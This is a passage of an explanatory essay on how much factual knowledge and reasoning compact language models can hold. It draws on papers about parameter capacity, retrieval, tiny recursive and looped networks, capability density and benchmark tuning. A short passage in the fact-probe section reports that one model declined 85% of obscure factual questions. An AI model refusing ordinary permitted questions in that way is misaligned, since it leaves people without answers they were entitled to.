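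Allen-Zhu and Li make a much bolder estimate. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at no more than 16 billion, which works out to about 0.7 bits per word. The library example uses 6 bits per word because it stores the text nearly word for word. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the knowledge in the text, and textbooks repeat much of what other textbooks say. But they don't show how they concluded that this knowledge fits in 14 billion bits. At 6 bits per word, the same texts would take about 60 billion parameters, too many for a compact model.

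Basareh and colleagues discuss a higher estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that memorizing Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues think the figure is too high because the models behind it had too little training. Storing "everything" could therefore take 7 billion parameters or a trillion, depending on the method. The storage limit stops a compact model from knowing every obscure fact on record, but not from knowing one field well.

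In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write its own study material, such as paraphrases, quizzes and links between facts, from the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 obscure questions. These pages make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. Training the model on this material raised its score on the questions from 7% to 66%, as high as the original model scored when given the right page. Training it repeatedly on the pages themselves raised the score to only 16%.

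They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens of study material. The resulting model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the full set of obscure questions from which they had taken the 3,449. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%. The 23.5% is far below the earlier 66%, though the two aren't strictly comparable because SimpleQA includes questions that don't rely on Wikipedia. At 2 bits per parameter, the model had room for 16 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li think Wikipedia and the textbooks contain. Most of what it failed to recall might therefore have fitted, and better training could raise the score. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall in released models also depends on how often a topic appears in the training text, as well as on model size.

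### Looking facts up

A model can look up facts that don't fit in its parameters, either online or on a disk, where the text of English Wikipedia takes up only about 27 GB. For simple questions, searching almost removes the disadvantage of a small model. *InfoAgent* (2025) describes a search system built on a model with fewer than 15 billion parameters that scored 90.4% on SimpleQA. A 32-billion-parameter search system scored 92.8%, and Kimi-Researcher, a large commercial one, scored 93.6%. Without search, the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 17.1%. Small models also do well when other software finds the documents for them. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) compared models for answering Russian questions from a document collection and found some compact ones good enough. The developers who ran the comparison chose one with 4 billion parameters for their own product.

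The same InfoAgent system did poorly on harder searches, because a system has to know what to look for in them. It scored only 15.3% on BrowseComp, a test made up of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least among the open systems of 2025. In a comparison in *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter system scored 15.7% and a 72-billion-parameter one scored 12.0%. The highest of these scores, 23.0%, came from a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts that uses 3 billion parameters at a time. The paper concludes that how a system gets and organizes information can matter as much as its size.

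Large models also find such searches difficult. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses complex questions about recent events, so that models can't rely on memory. With web tools, Claude Opus 4.8 came first on the English questions with 46.2%, ahead of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with 42.0%. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a similar test based on Korean websites, describes models searching in the wrong direction, picking the wrong result, failing to connect information from different sites and losing track of what they have already established. Knowing more facts would help with some of this, since someone who knows a field has a better idea of where to look, but much of it depends on skill.

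The system also needs access to the information. A company that runs a search engine can log or refuse suspicious queries, and a search can't find information that nobody has written down. A collection of documents on the user's own disk avoids the first problem, and it may not have to be very large. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them passages from document collections of different sizes. A collection with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that is about 12 GB of text. Most of the benefit remained even when the collection contained only text the model had been trained on.

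Singh and colleagues also found that giving models documents doesn't make small ones equal to large ones. The passages raised the probability of the correct answer most in the smaller models. But on multiple-choice tests, where a model also has to reject plausible wrong answers, accuracy improved more in the larger ones. The study used a simple search method and tested no model above 3 billion parameters, so documents may help a model large enough to fill a gaming card's memory more than these results suggest.

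Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they supplied the right Wikipedia page, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 66% of the questions and a 70-billion-parameter version answered 91%. The larger model had also been trained to follow instructions, so size isn't the only difference between them. But both were given the facts, so the gap must come from how well they used them. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that, for questions that need a lot of reasoning, a model with better search still needs enough parameters to work with what it finds.

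## Experiments on how much reasoning fits in a small network

A language model with 24 layers does 24 rounds of computation for each token. Some problems need more rounds because each step depends on the result of the step before. Adding layers would provide more rounds but also add parameters, whereas reusing the same parameters takes more time but no more storage.

A network can reuse its parameters in two ways. In a looped network, the output of the last layer goes back into the first, so 4 layers that run 6 times give 24 rounds of computation. In a model that writes out its reasoning, each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. Looping keeps the intermediate results inside the network as lists of numbers, while written reasoning turns them into text that takes up room in the context window.

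Both methods slow a model down. With four loops, a gaming card has to read every parameter four times per token, so the limit of 74 tokens a second for a 13.5 GB model falls to about 18. Written reasoning can take far longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. At 74 tokens a second, 138,000 tokens would take about half an hour.

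### A puzzle solver with 7 million parameters

That puzzle comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that use puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge, so ARC-AGI comes close to testing procedural skill alone. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format with harder puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues, at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

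*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It works with the puzzle, a current answer and a scratchpad of intermediate results, all represented as numbers. The two layers first update the scratchpad six times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the scratchpad's previous contents. They then update the answer using the scratchpad. These seven passes make up one round, and three rounds make up one revision. Sixteen revisions therefore take 336 passes, or 672 layers of computation, using the parameters of only two layers. During training, the network gets a correction after every revision, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has.

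Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the parts of this design on Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 very hard Sudokus for training and 423,000 for testing. A version with two layers and 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of the test puzzles. A version with four layers and half as many scratchpad updates, which takes about the same computation, solved 79.5%. The two-layer version solved 73.7% when given less than a third of the passes. An ordinary network with 27 million parameters, which had to answer in one go, solved none. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks do worse here because they memorize the few training examples, but has no theory to support this.

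On ARC-AGI, the Tiny Recursive Model outscored several large models of the time:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | Not given | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

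DeepSeek R1 has almost 100,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model but scored about a third as high on ARC-AGI-1. Grok 4 was already well ahead of both. The comparison also favors the small network because it trained only on puzzles of this kind, while the large models are built for many tasks, such as writing essays and code.

### What produced the score

Two months later, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public copy of the model that scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 to find what the score depended on.

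Part of the network's accuracy came from repetition. The standard procedure makes about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, mirroring, shifting and recoloring the grids. The network solves every copy, and then ordinary software reverses the alterations and finds the most common answer. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) puts the number of copies at about 880, with the two most common answers serving as the two attempts. When Roye-Azar and colleagues ran the network once on the original puzzle, accuracy fell from 40% to 29.25%. Each pass takes about 32 milliseconds on a data-center chip, so 1,000 passes take only about half a minute.

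The network also depended completely on a tag identifying each puzzle, which is a list of numbers learned during training. When the researchers replaced the tags with a blank one or with the tags of other puzzles, the score dropped to zero. They suggest that a tag works like a key that retrieves the procedure for one puzzle, which the two layers then carry out. Training never includes the answers to the test puzzles, but the network has to train on a puzzle's example pairs before it can solve that puzzle, so it can't take on a new one the way a person would.

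The figure of 7 million parameters is also misleading, because it covers only the two layers and leaves out the tags. Jolicoeur-Martineau used 960 puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, with 1,000 altered copies of each, and gave every copy its own tag of 512 numbers. The tags contain about 490 million numbers in total, 70 times as many as the layers. The Sudoku result doesn't have this problem, because the network had never seen the 423,000 test puzzles and so can't have had a tag for each.

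Repeated revision mattered less than expected on ARC-AGI-1. The answer after the first step was right for 38.25% of the puzzles, and further steps raised this only to 40.5%. Roye-Azar and colleagues tested only one trained copy on one set of puzzles, so their finding may not apply to other versions. Revision may still help the network learn. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an earlier ARC Prize analysis of the model's 27-million-parameter predecessor, in which training with repeated revision raised accuracy from 19% to 39%.

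### Later versions

Extra revisions help on Sudoku. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, built a simpler network of the same size and trained it with 16 revisions. Without any change to its 5 million parameters, it solved 85.1% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with 8 revisions, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. A version for ARC-AGI scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. They also list the Universal Reasoning Model, a looped network with twice as many layers and twice as much training, which scored 53.8% and 16.0% on the same benchmarks with only one attempt per puzzle.

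Glass and colleagues also found a mistake in the original maze experiment. The training program rotated and mirrored mazes along with their solutions, but when a maze has several shortest paths, the rotated solution may not be the one the test counts as correct. With this fixed, the original design solved 94.5% of the mazes instead of 85.3%, so the first published score had understated what a network of that size could do.

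A network can also use its time to make separate attempts at a problem. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) added random noise to the scratchpad, ran 100 attempts side by side and chose the answer that the network rated most likely to be correct. On a set of pencil puzzles, such as Sudoku and Nurikabe, this and some extra revisions raised accuracy from 62.6% to 91.2% without retraining. With the same amount of computation, 100 attempts with 16 revisions each reached 89.8%, while a single attempt with 1,600 revisions reached 69.4%. A single attempt often gets stuck near a wrong answer. On one puzzle that the network had failed, 92 of the 100 noisy attempts got stuck in the same place and 8 found the solution.

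Seven leading language models from early 2026 together solved 55.1% of the same pencil puzzles, even though a puzzle counted as solved if any one of them got it right. But the test had only 49 puzzles, and the small network had trained on thousands of puzzles of the same kinds. On ARC-AGI-2, the noisy attempts left the two-attempt score unchanged at 9.7%. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the network can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on that benchmark.

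An even smaller network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters, which take up about 150 kilobytes at 16 bits each. It starts each puzzle with random parameters and trains on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on a mid-range gaming graphics card. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles this way.

Large models have since scored far higher. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Large models can also become more accurate by taking more time, so a small model can make up for its size this way only if the large model isn't given extra time too. Chollet and colleagues describe software from the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its solutions. It raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle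 rose from $0.81 to $31.

### Looped language models

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied looping to general language models, which can read and write text, unlike the puzzle networks. Its Ouro models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and run their whole stack of layers up to four times for each token. After each loop, a small added component estimates whether to stop, so that easy tokens can take less time.

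To find out what looping improves, Zhu and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, using models with 1 million to 40 million parameters. Looped and unlooped models both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

But looping did help models use what they had stored. In one test, models had to work out nested sums and products, taking the remainder after division by 23 at each step, without writing down any working. This requires knowing a small arithmetic table and applying it many times in the right order. On problems with 24 operations, a 3-layer network got 11% right, and the same network looped four times got 92%. An ordinary 12-layer network, which does as much computation as the looped one but has four times as many layers to store, got 35%. Looped models also needed fewer training examples to answer questions that combine several stored facts, such as who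 is the teacher of a certain person's instructor.

Zhu and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests one reason. Suppose a network has to determine whether a chain of links connects two people. Following the chain one link at a time takes as many steps as there are links. A looped network can instead combine all the links at once. It finds every connection two links long in the first loop and every connection four links long in the second. The length keeps doubling, so a chain of 1,000 links takes about 10 loops. However, the network in the proof gets wider as the number of people grows, and it also differs from ordinary language models in several ways.

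In *CHASE*, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect with Mamba, a type of network that reads text without a transformer's attention mechanism. On the same arithmetic with 24 operations, a network with 4 layers looped 6 times got 99.35% right, while one with 24 separate layers, which did the same number of rounds, got 37.45% right.

The 24-layer network could in principle have matched the looped network, since the two would be identical if its six groups of four layers all had the same parameters. Training didn't find that solution. Zhu and colleagues suggest that looping helps because it leaves far fewer possibilities to search, including the repeated step. The experiment demonstrates that 4 layers are enough for this task, and that a larger network can fail because training doesn't find a solution the network could represent.

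Looping helped less with predicting ordinary text. Yu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A 6-layer Mamba network scored 21.96. Looping it four times improved the score to 19.98, but a network with 24 separate layers reached 16.15, so looping closed only about a third of the gap.

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary transformers on 22 tests. Every network in the table below does 24 rounds of computation per token. The simple reasoning tasks include copying words and tracking variables, for example finding c when a = 3, b = 8 and c = a. The closed-book questions require the model to recall facts from memory.

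| Layers | Separate layers to store | Closed-book questions | Simple reasoning | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, each run once | 24 | 18.6 | 34.6 | 13.6 |
| 12, run twice | 12 | 15.3 | 41.2 | 3.3 |
| 12, with only the middle 4 looped | 12 | 17.0 | 39.9 | 6.9 |
| 4, run six times | 4 | 15.1 | 33.8 | 3.4 |

The looped networks did worse on the factual questions. Those with half the layers did better than the full network on simple reasoning, and even the one with a sixth of the layers nearly matched it. But the looped networks did much worse on math word problems, which require a model to interpret a situation described in ordinary language and choose the right operation. Repeating the same layers probably doesn't help much with that.

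The Ouro models give a better idea of how much looping helps a finished language model. Before either model had its final training for reasoning, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro scored 55.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, against 53.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. On a set of competition math problems, it scored 90.9% against 62.3%. After that final training, Ouro was slightly ahead on olympiad problems, with 76.4% against 75.3%, but Qwen3 was ahead on the 2025 questions from AIME, an American math competition, with 66.7% against 50.3%. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, overall, Ouro models perform as well as ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters. Some of that gain may come from the training text, since the two models learned from different collections and Ouro's included many worked problems.

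Adding loops helps only up to a point. The larger Ouro model was trained with up to four loops, and its reasoning version scored 19% on the olympiad problems with one loop, 76% with four and 39% with eight. Looping can also require more working memory, because each loop stores its own data about the text so far. Zhu and colleagues found that the model can discard the data from all but the last loop while it is writing. This cut the memory needed for that data to a quarter and lowered the score on grade-school math problems by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

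### Chess

Chess is the clearest example of superhuman skill in a tiny system. In 2009, the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Its performance rating was 2898, slightly above the highest official rating any person has held, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The phone examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

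Stockfish, a free chess program, has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12 in 2020. That version's network had about 10 million parameters and came in a 21 MB file, and later versions use larger networks. On an ordinary computer, the program is far stronger than any human, with a rating of roughly 3500 on lists based on games between programs.

Most of this strength comes from using the network repeatedly. Stockfish searches huge numbers of possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose moves without looking ahead, using Stockfish's evaluations as training data. Their network had 270 million parameters, 27 times as many as Stockfish 12's, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings tend to be higher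 than official ones. That is grandmaster level but well below Stockfish.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said that playing strong chess takes less than an insect brain. A rough count of connections supports this. A fruit fly's brain has about 50 million synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which is five times the number of parameters in Stockfish 12's network. However, a synapse and a parameter aren't equivalent, and the fly also uses its synapses to see, fly, find food and mate.

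### From narrow skill to broad competence

Sudoku, nested arithmetic and chess all break down into many repetitions of a few kinds of step. A network needs parameters for each kind of step, but repeating a step only takes more time. A long chain of reasoning therefore doesn't require a large network if its steps are similar enough. The mathematical results on trading memory for time already allowed for this, but they didn't show that ordinary training would find such compact solutions, as it did in these experiments.

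Broad competence requires many kinds of steps, knowledge of when to use them, and facts to apply them to. Looping doesn't reduce the number of things a network has to learn. The tiny networks' best scores fall as the variety of the puzzles increases, from about 99% on Sudoku and 91% on five kinds of pencil puzzle to around 50% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 to 16% on ARC-AGI-2, where every puzzle has a new rule. The puzzles also get harder, so variety can't be the only cause. The design was specialized too, since the version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes.

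A compact model with 27 billion parameters has room for about 3,900 networks of 7 million parameters each. Nobody knows whether a few thousand skills of that size would add up to general competence. Real skills overlap, so a single model could share parameters between them and fit in more. But a collection of specialized networks would need a way to choose among them and combine their results, and a new problem might require a skill that none of them has.

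The results suggest that the compression seen in puzzle networks carries over only partly to general language models. On ARC-AGI-1, a tiny network beat a model with almost 100,000 times as many parameters, or about 1,400 times as many if the tiny network's tags are counted. Looping made general language models perform like ordinary models with two or three times as many parameters. If that also held for a 27-billion-parameter model, which nobody has shown, looping would make it perform like an ordinary model with about 54 to 81 billion parameters. That gain would be useful, but small compared with the gap between a compact model and one with a trillion parameters. Other techniques could add to it.

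Chollet and colleagues argue that the reasoning ability of current AI systems depends more than people's does on how well their training covered the subject. If so, a small model's limited room for facts would also limit its reasoning in any field it hadn't studied closely. They regard this dependence as a flaw in today's methods and call for new ones that separate knowledge from reasoning. Such methods would help small models most, because these models could then look up facts and use their parameters for skills.

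A system without broad competence could still be dangerous if its users supplied the abilities it lacked. Chess suited small programs because a computer can play millions of practice games, and the winner of each is easy to determine automatically. Searching software for security flaws is similar, since a program can often check automatically whether an attack worked. Laboratory biology is much less like chess, because a failed experiment can take days and use up materials, and the cause of the failure may remain unclear.

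## What released models show about size and ability

Besides looping, developers get more out of a given number of parameters by training small models for longer, cleaning the training text and distilling from larger models. The models they release show the combined effect, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure in *Densing Law of LLMs* (large language models). They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's score, divided by the number the model actually has. They found that the highest density among open models was doubling roughly every three months.

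### How capability density works

A model with 4 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion. The reference models are all trained the same way. Nobody has built one of every size, so Xiao and colleagues used formulas to estimate how the missing ones would score.

They trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text and measured each one's loss L on the test questions. The loss is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct reasoning and answer. They then fitted the formula

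L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. Models this small mostly do no better than guessing on the tests. The researchers therefore used stronger models, some with tens of billions of parameters, to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score. To find a model's effective size, they start from its score, read the matching loss off the curve and solve the formula for N, with D set to a trillion tokens.

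The tests were exam questions from many subjects, reasoning puzzles, math problems and two sets of short programming tasks. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, so a version with 7 billion parameters did no better than a reference model with 700 million. In 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the researchers' own MiniCPM-3-4B reached densities of about 3. The first version of the paper covered 29 models and gave a doubling time for density of 3.3 months. A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 51 models. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives its doubling time as 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025.

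Much of the increase comes from longer training. Llama-1 learned from 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 from 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues credit most of the rise in density to larger and cleaner sets of training text. The extra training happens once and doesn't make the finished model harder to run. Compressing a finished model works less well. The researchers looked at five models that developers had made by distilling or pruning a larger one (pruning removes the less useful parts), and four had a lower density than the original. They suspect that these models weren't trained enough after compression.

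The formula also exaggerates improvements at high scores. Because D is fixed at a trillion tokens, the second term, bD^(−β), is constant, and no reference model can have a loss below it, however large the model is. As a model's score approaches the one that corresponds to this loss, its effective size grows toward infinity, so a small improvement can look like a big jump in density.

### Why the doubling has to stop

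Over two years, a doubling every 3.5 months multiplies density by 2^(24/3.5), or about 116. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters has the highest density of its day. If the trend held, later models could match its scores with far fewer parameters:

| Time since release | Doublings | Parameters needed for the same scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4 | 93 billion |
| 2 years | 6.9 | 8.6 billion |
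| 4 years | 13.7 | 74 million |
| 10 years | 34.3 | 48 |

The 48-parameter model in the last row couldn't pass exams in dozens of subjects, because many of the answers are facts it would have to store. At 16 bits each, its parameters hold 768 bits, enough for about 128 words of well-compressed text. So the doubling has to slow down, but we can't tell from the trend when it will. The limits on storing facts set a minimum size for tests of recall, but nobody has a comparable figure for reasoning.

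No score can exceed 100%, so the tests may stop being useful before the models stop improving. Xiao and colleagues say that researchers will have to keep replacing them. They expect the trend to last for a considerable time because companies have strong reasons to keep investing, and they think the trend could speed up if AI systems start doing the research. Both reasons concern the effort put into improving models and leave open how much skill a parameter can hold.

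### Compact models in late 2026

*Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, by the company Artificial Analysis, ranks open models in this size range by the Progress Index, which combines results from the company's own tests. In November 2026, Nanbeige4.3-33B came first with 306 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B second with 303. K2 Horizon 7B scored 263, ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B with 254, although Gemma had been one of the two best models of its size in April. After about eight months, a model with less than a quarter of the parameters had matched Gemma. This is close to the fivefold reduction in parameters that the densing law predicts. One pair of models proves little, but it doesn't suggest that progress has stalled since April 2025, when the published data end.

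Models can also improve without getting larger. 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares Qwen3.8 27B with Qwen3.6 27B, which came out four months earlier and has the same number of parameters. The newer model scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software (61.7 versus 53.5), and on JobBench, a test of professional work (33.4 versus 21.8).

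Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares small models with the largest ones on a different scale, the Intelligence Index. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, as did OpenAI's GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting. The best models of any size, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, scored 57. Gemma 3, from March 2025, had scored 10. By August, Qwen3.8 27B had reached 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, but the company had changed some of the tests since April, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The best models have also improved, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, entered the index in second place.

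Small models get their best scores by reasoning at great length. Qwen3.8 27B wrote 160 million tokens while taking the index's tests, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. For *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran a 17 GB version of the model on his own computers. When he asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, it wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before 3,223 tokens of output, which took 21 minutes. At that speed, about 20 tokens a second, a machine working on one answer at a time would need three months to write 160 million tokens.

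The model keeps most of its ability when it reasons less, though. On the Progress Index, Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 at its highest reasoning setting, 283 at its lowest, and 262 with reasoning turned off. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored 37 on the Intelligence Index without reasoning, compared with 42 with it, and used a quarter as many tokens. So someone running such a model on a gaming PC could save long reasoning for the hardest steps of a task.

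In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It based this on the Intelligence Index, two sets of exam-style questions, and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The April 2026 figures fit the estimate. A compact model matched the medium setting of GPT-5 within about eight months of GPT-5's release in August 2025, though the lag behind the highest setting would be somewhat longer. According to a newer Epoch AI figure, the best open models of any size have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Most of those leading open models are far too big for a gaming card, so compact models presumably lag by more than four months.

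If the lag is still at most a year, a gaming PC in December 2026 can run a model that matches the best models of December 2025 on these tests. A danger that first appears in the largest models would then reach home computers about a year later, unless it depends on something the tests don't measure.

### Tuning for the tests

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. A developer can do this by training a model on the test questions or on large numbers of similar ones. Xiao and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by excluding fine-tuned models. But they note that many developers now mix fine-tuning data into earlier training, which has inflated some models' scores.

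Developers also choose which results to publish. 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) reported that Qwen3.8 27B beat Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from six months earlier, on SWE-bench Pro and on a test of computer use. It also quoted a blogger who pointed out that most of the scores came from Alibaba's own tests. Artificial Analysis has since run independent tests and ranked the model near the top of its size class. Selective reporting by Alibaba can't explain that ranking, though practice on similar questions might.

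Memorization of test answers is unlikely to explain the whole trend. SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, has been public since 2024, and Lin and colleagues greatly raised a small model's score by training it on the right Wikipedia pages. Developers who wanted to cheat could easily have raised their SimpleQA scores the same way. But in a comparison of ten open models, scores at a given size have barely changed over time. Practice on similar problems is harder to rule out. It produces real skill, though in a narrower area than the benchmark's name suggests.

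Tuning makes a benchmark a poor guide to a model's general ability. But a small model could be dangerous without general ability, because someone who wanted a compact model for one harmful task would tune it for that task.

### A test of obscure facts

The one large exception in the April comparison was AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers to factual questions and penalizes wrong ones on a scale from −100 to 100. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, while GPT-5 on its medium setting scored −10. A larger model in the Qwen3.5 family, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. Artificial Analysis concluded that small models can't close this gap by reasoning for longer. On tasks that require a model to use tools and work through many steps, Qwen3.5 27B led GPT-5 by 55 to 46.

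*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) studied the gap with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A question in the first tier asks for the capital of Portugal, one in the fourth asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded, and many in the hardest tiers ask about the work of little-known computer scientists. Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning, such as those whose answers follow from a naming rule.

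Each question's tier depended on the weakest model that got it right. For the first five tiers, these models had half a billion, 7.6 billion, 32 billion, 235 billion and a trillion parameters, and the sixth tier used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Questions that all six models got wrong made up the seventh.

Li then tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, so a trillion-parameter model would score about 25 points higher than one with 27 billion. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active at a time, as one would expect from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on stored facts.

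A tenfold increase in parameters lets a model store about ten times as many facts but adds only a fixed number of points to its score. This is because obscure facts vastly outnumber well-known ones, and a test can sample only a few of them. The tiers also contribute to this pattern, because Li defined them using models of increasing size. But an earlier study by Kandpal and colleagues, which Li cites, found the same relationship for rare facts in another family of models, without these tiers.

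Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, adjusting for size, to look for progress over time. If the densing law applied to obscure facts, the score at a given size should have risen by 1.3 points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, with an uncertainty range of −0.04 to 0.33, so the rise can't be distinguished from no change. Even at 0.33 points a month, the number of parameters needed for a given score would halve only about every 14 months. The data therefore rule out a halving time close to the densing law's 3.5 months, but not slower progress.

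Li also collected developers' published scores on standard tests and made the same adjustment:

| Test | Models | Change per month at a given size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | +2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | +0.8 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | +0.6 points |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | +0.03 points |
| Li's questions (obscure facts) | 100 | +0.13 points |

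Scores rose fastest on the science questions, which demand the most reasoning. Developers chose to publish the scores in these rows, so tuning could explain part of the rise. For the last row, however, Li tested all 100 models with the same questions.

### What a replication changed

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, attracted attention mainly because it estimated the sizes of closed models, which their developers keep secret. It estimated each model's size from its score, using the line that relates score to parameters, and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran that version's analysis in a post on the forum LessWrong and found two serious problems.

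Of the 1,400 questions, 131 were flagged as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these asked about a researcher who shares a name with another researcher, and others asked about places that share a name. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about the location of Cape Simpson was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too.

The other problem was in the scoring. Li's first version subtracted a point for every wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often. Models under a billion parameters scored about 0.05 with this floor and about −0.39 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Large models lost much less, so removing the floor widened the gap between small and large models.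 Each additional point then corresponded to a smaller increase in size, and the estimates for the best closed models shrank. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 dropped to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust that number either, and take the size of the change as evidence that the method can't yet measure closed models.

Li has since revised the paper, thanking them for the corrections. The new version doesn't penalize wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and it drops 89 questions. The results for the 93 and 100 open models come from this version. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals add to the uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it may know just as much, because it declined to answer 85% of the questions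 in the fifth tier, while the older model declined 15%.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-5.5 is about 60 times or several hundred times as large as a 27-billion-parameter model. This uncertainty doesn't affect the results for open models, because their developers publish the sizes. Benjamin and Lawrence checked their finding of no time trend in several ways, including comparing models only within the same company or family and leaving out the models that defined the tiers. In every check, the change was less than 0.4 points a month in either direction. The link between size and recall also remained.

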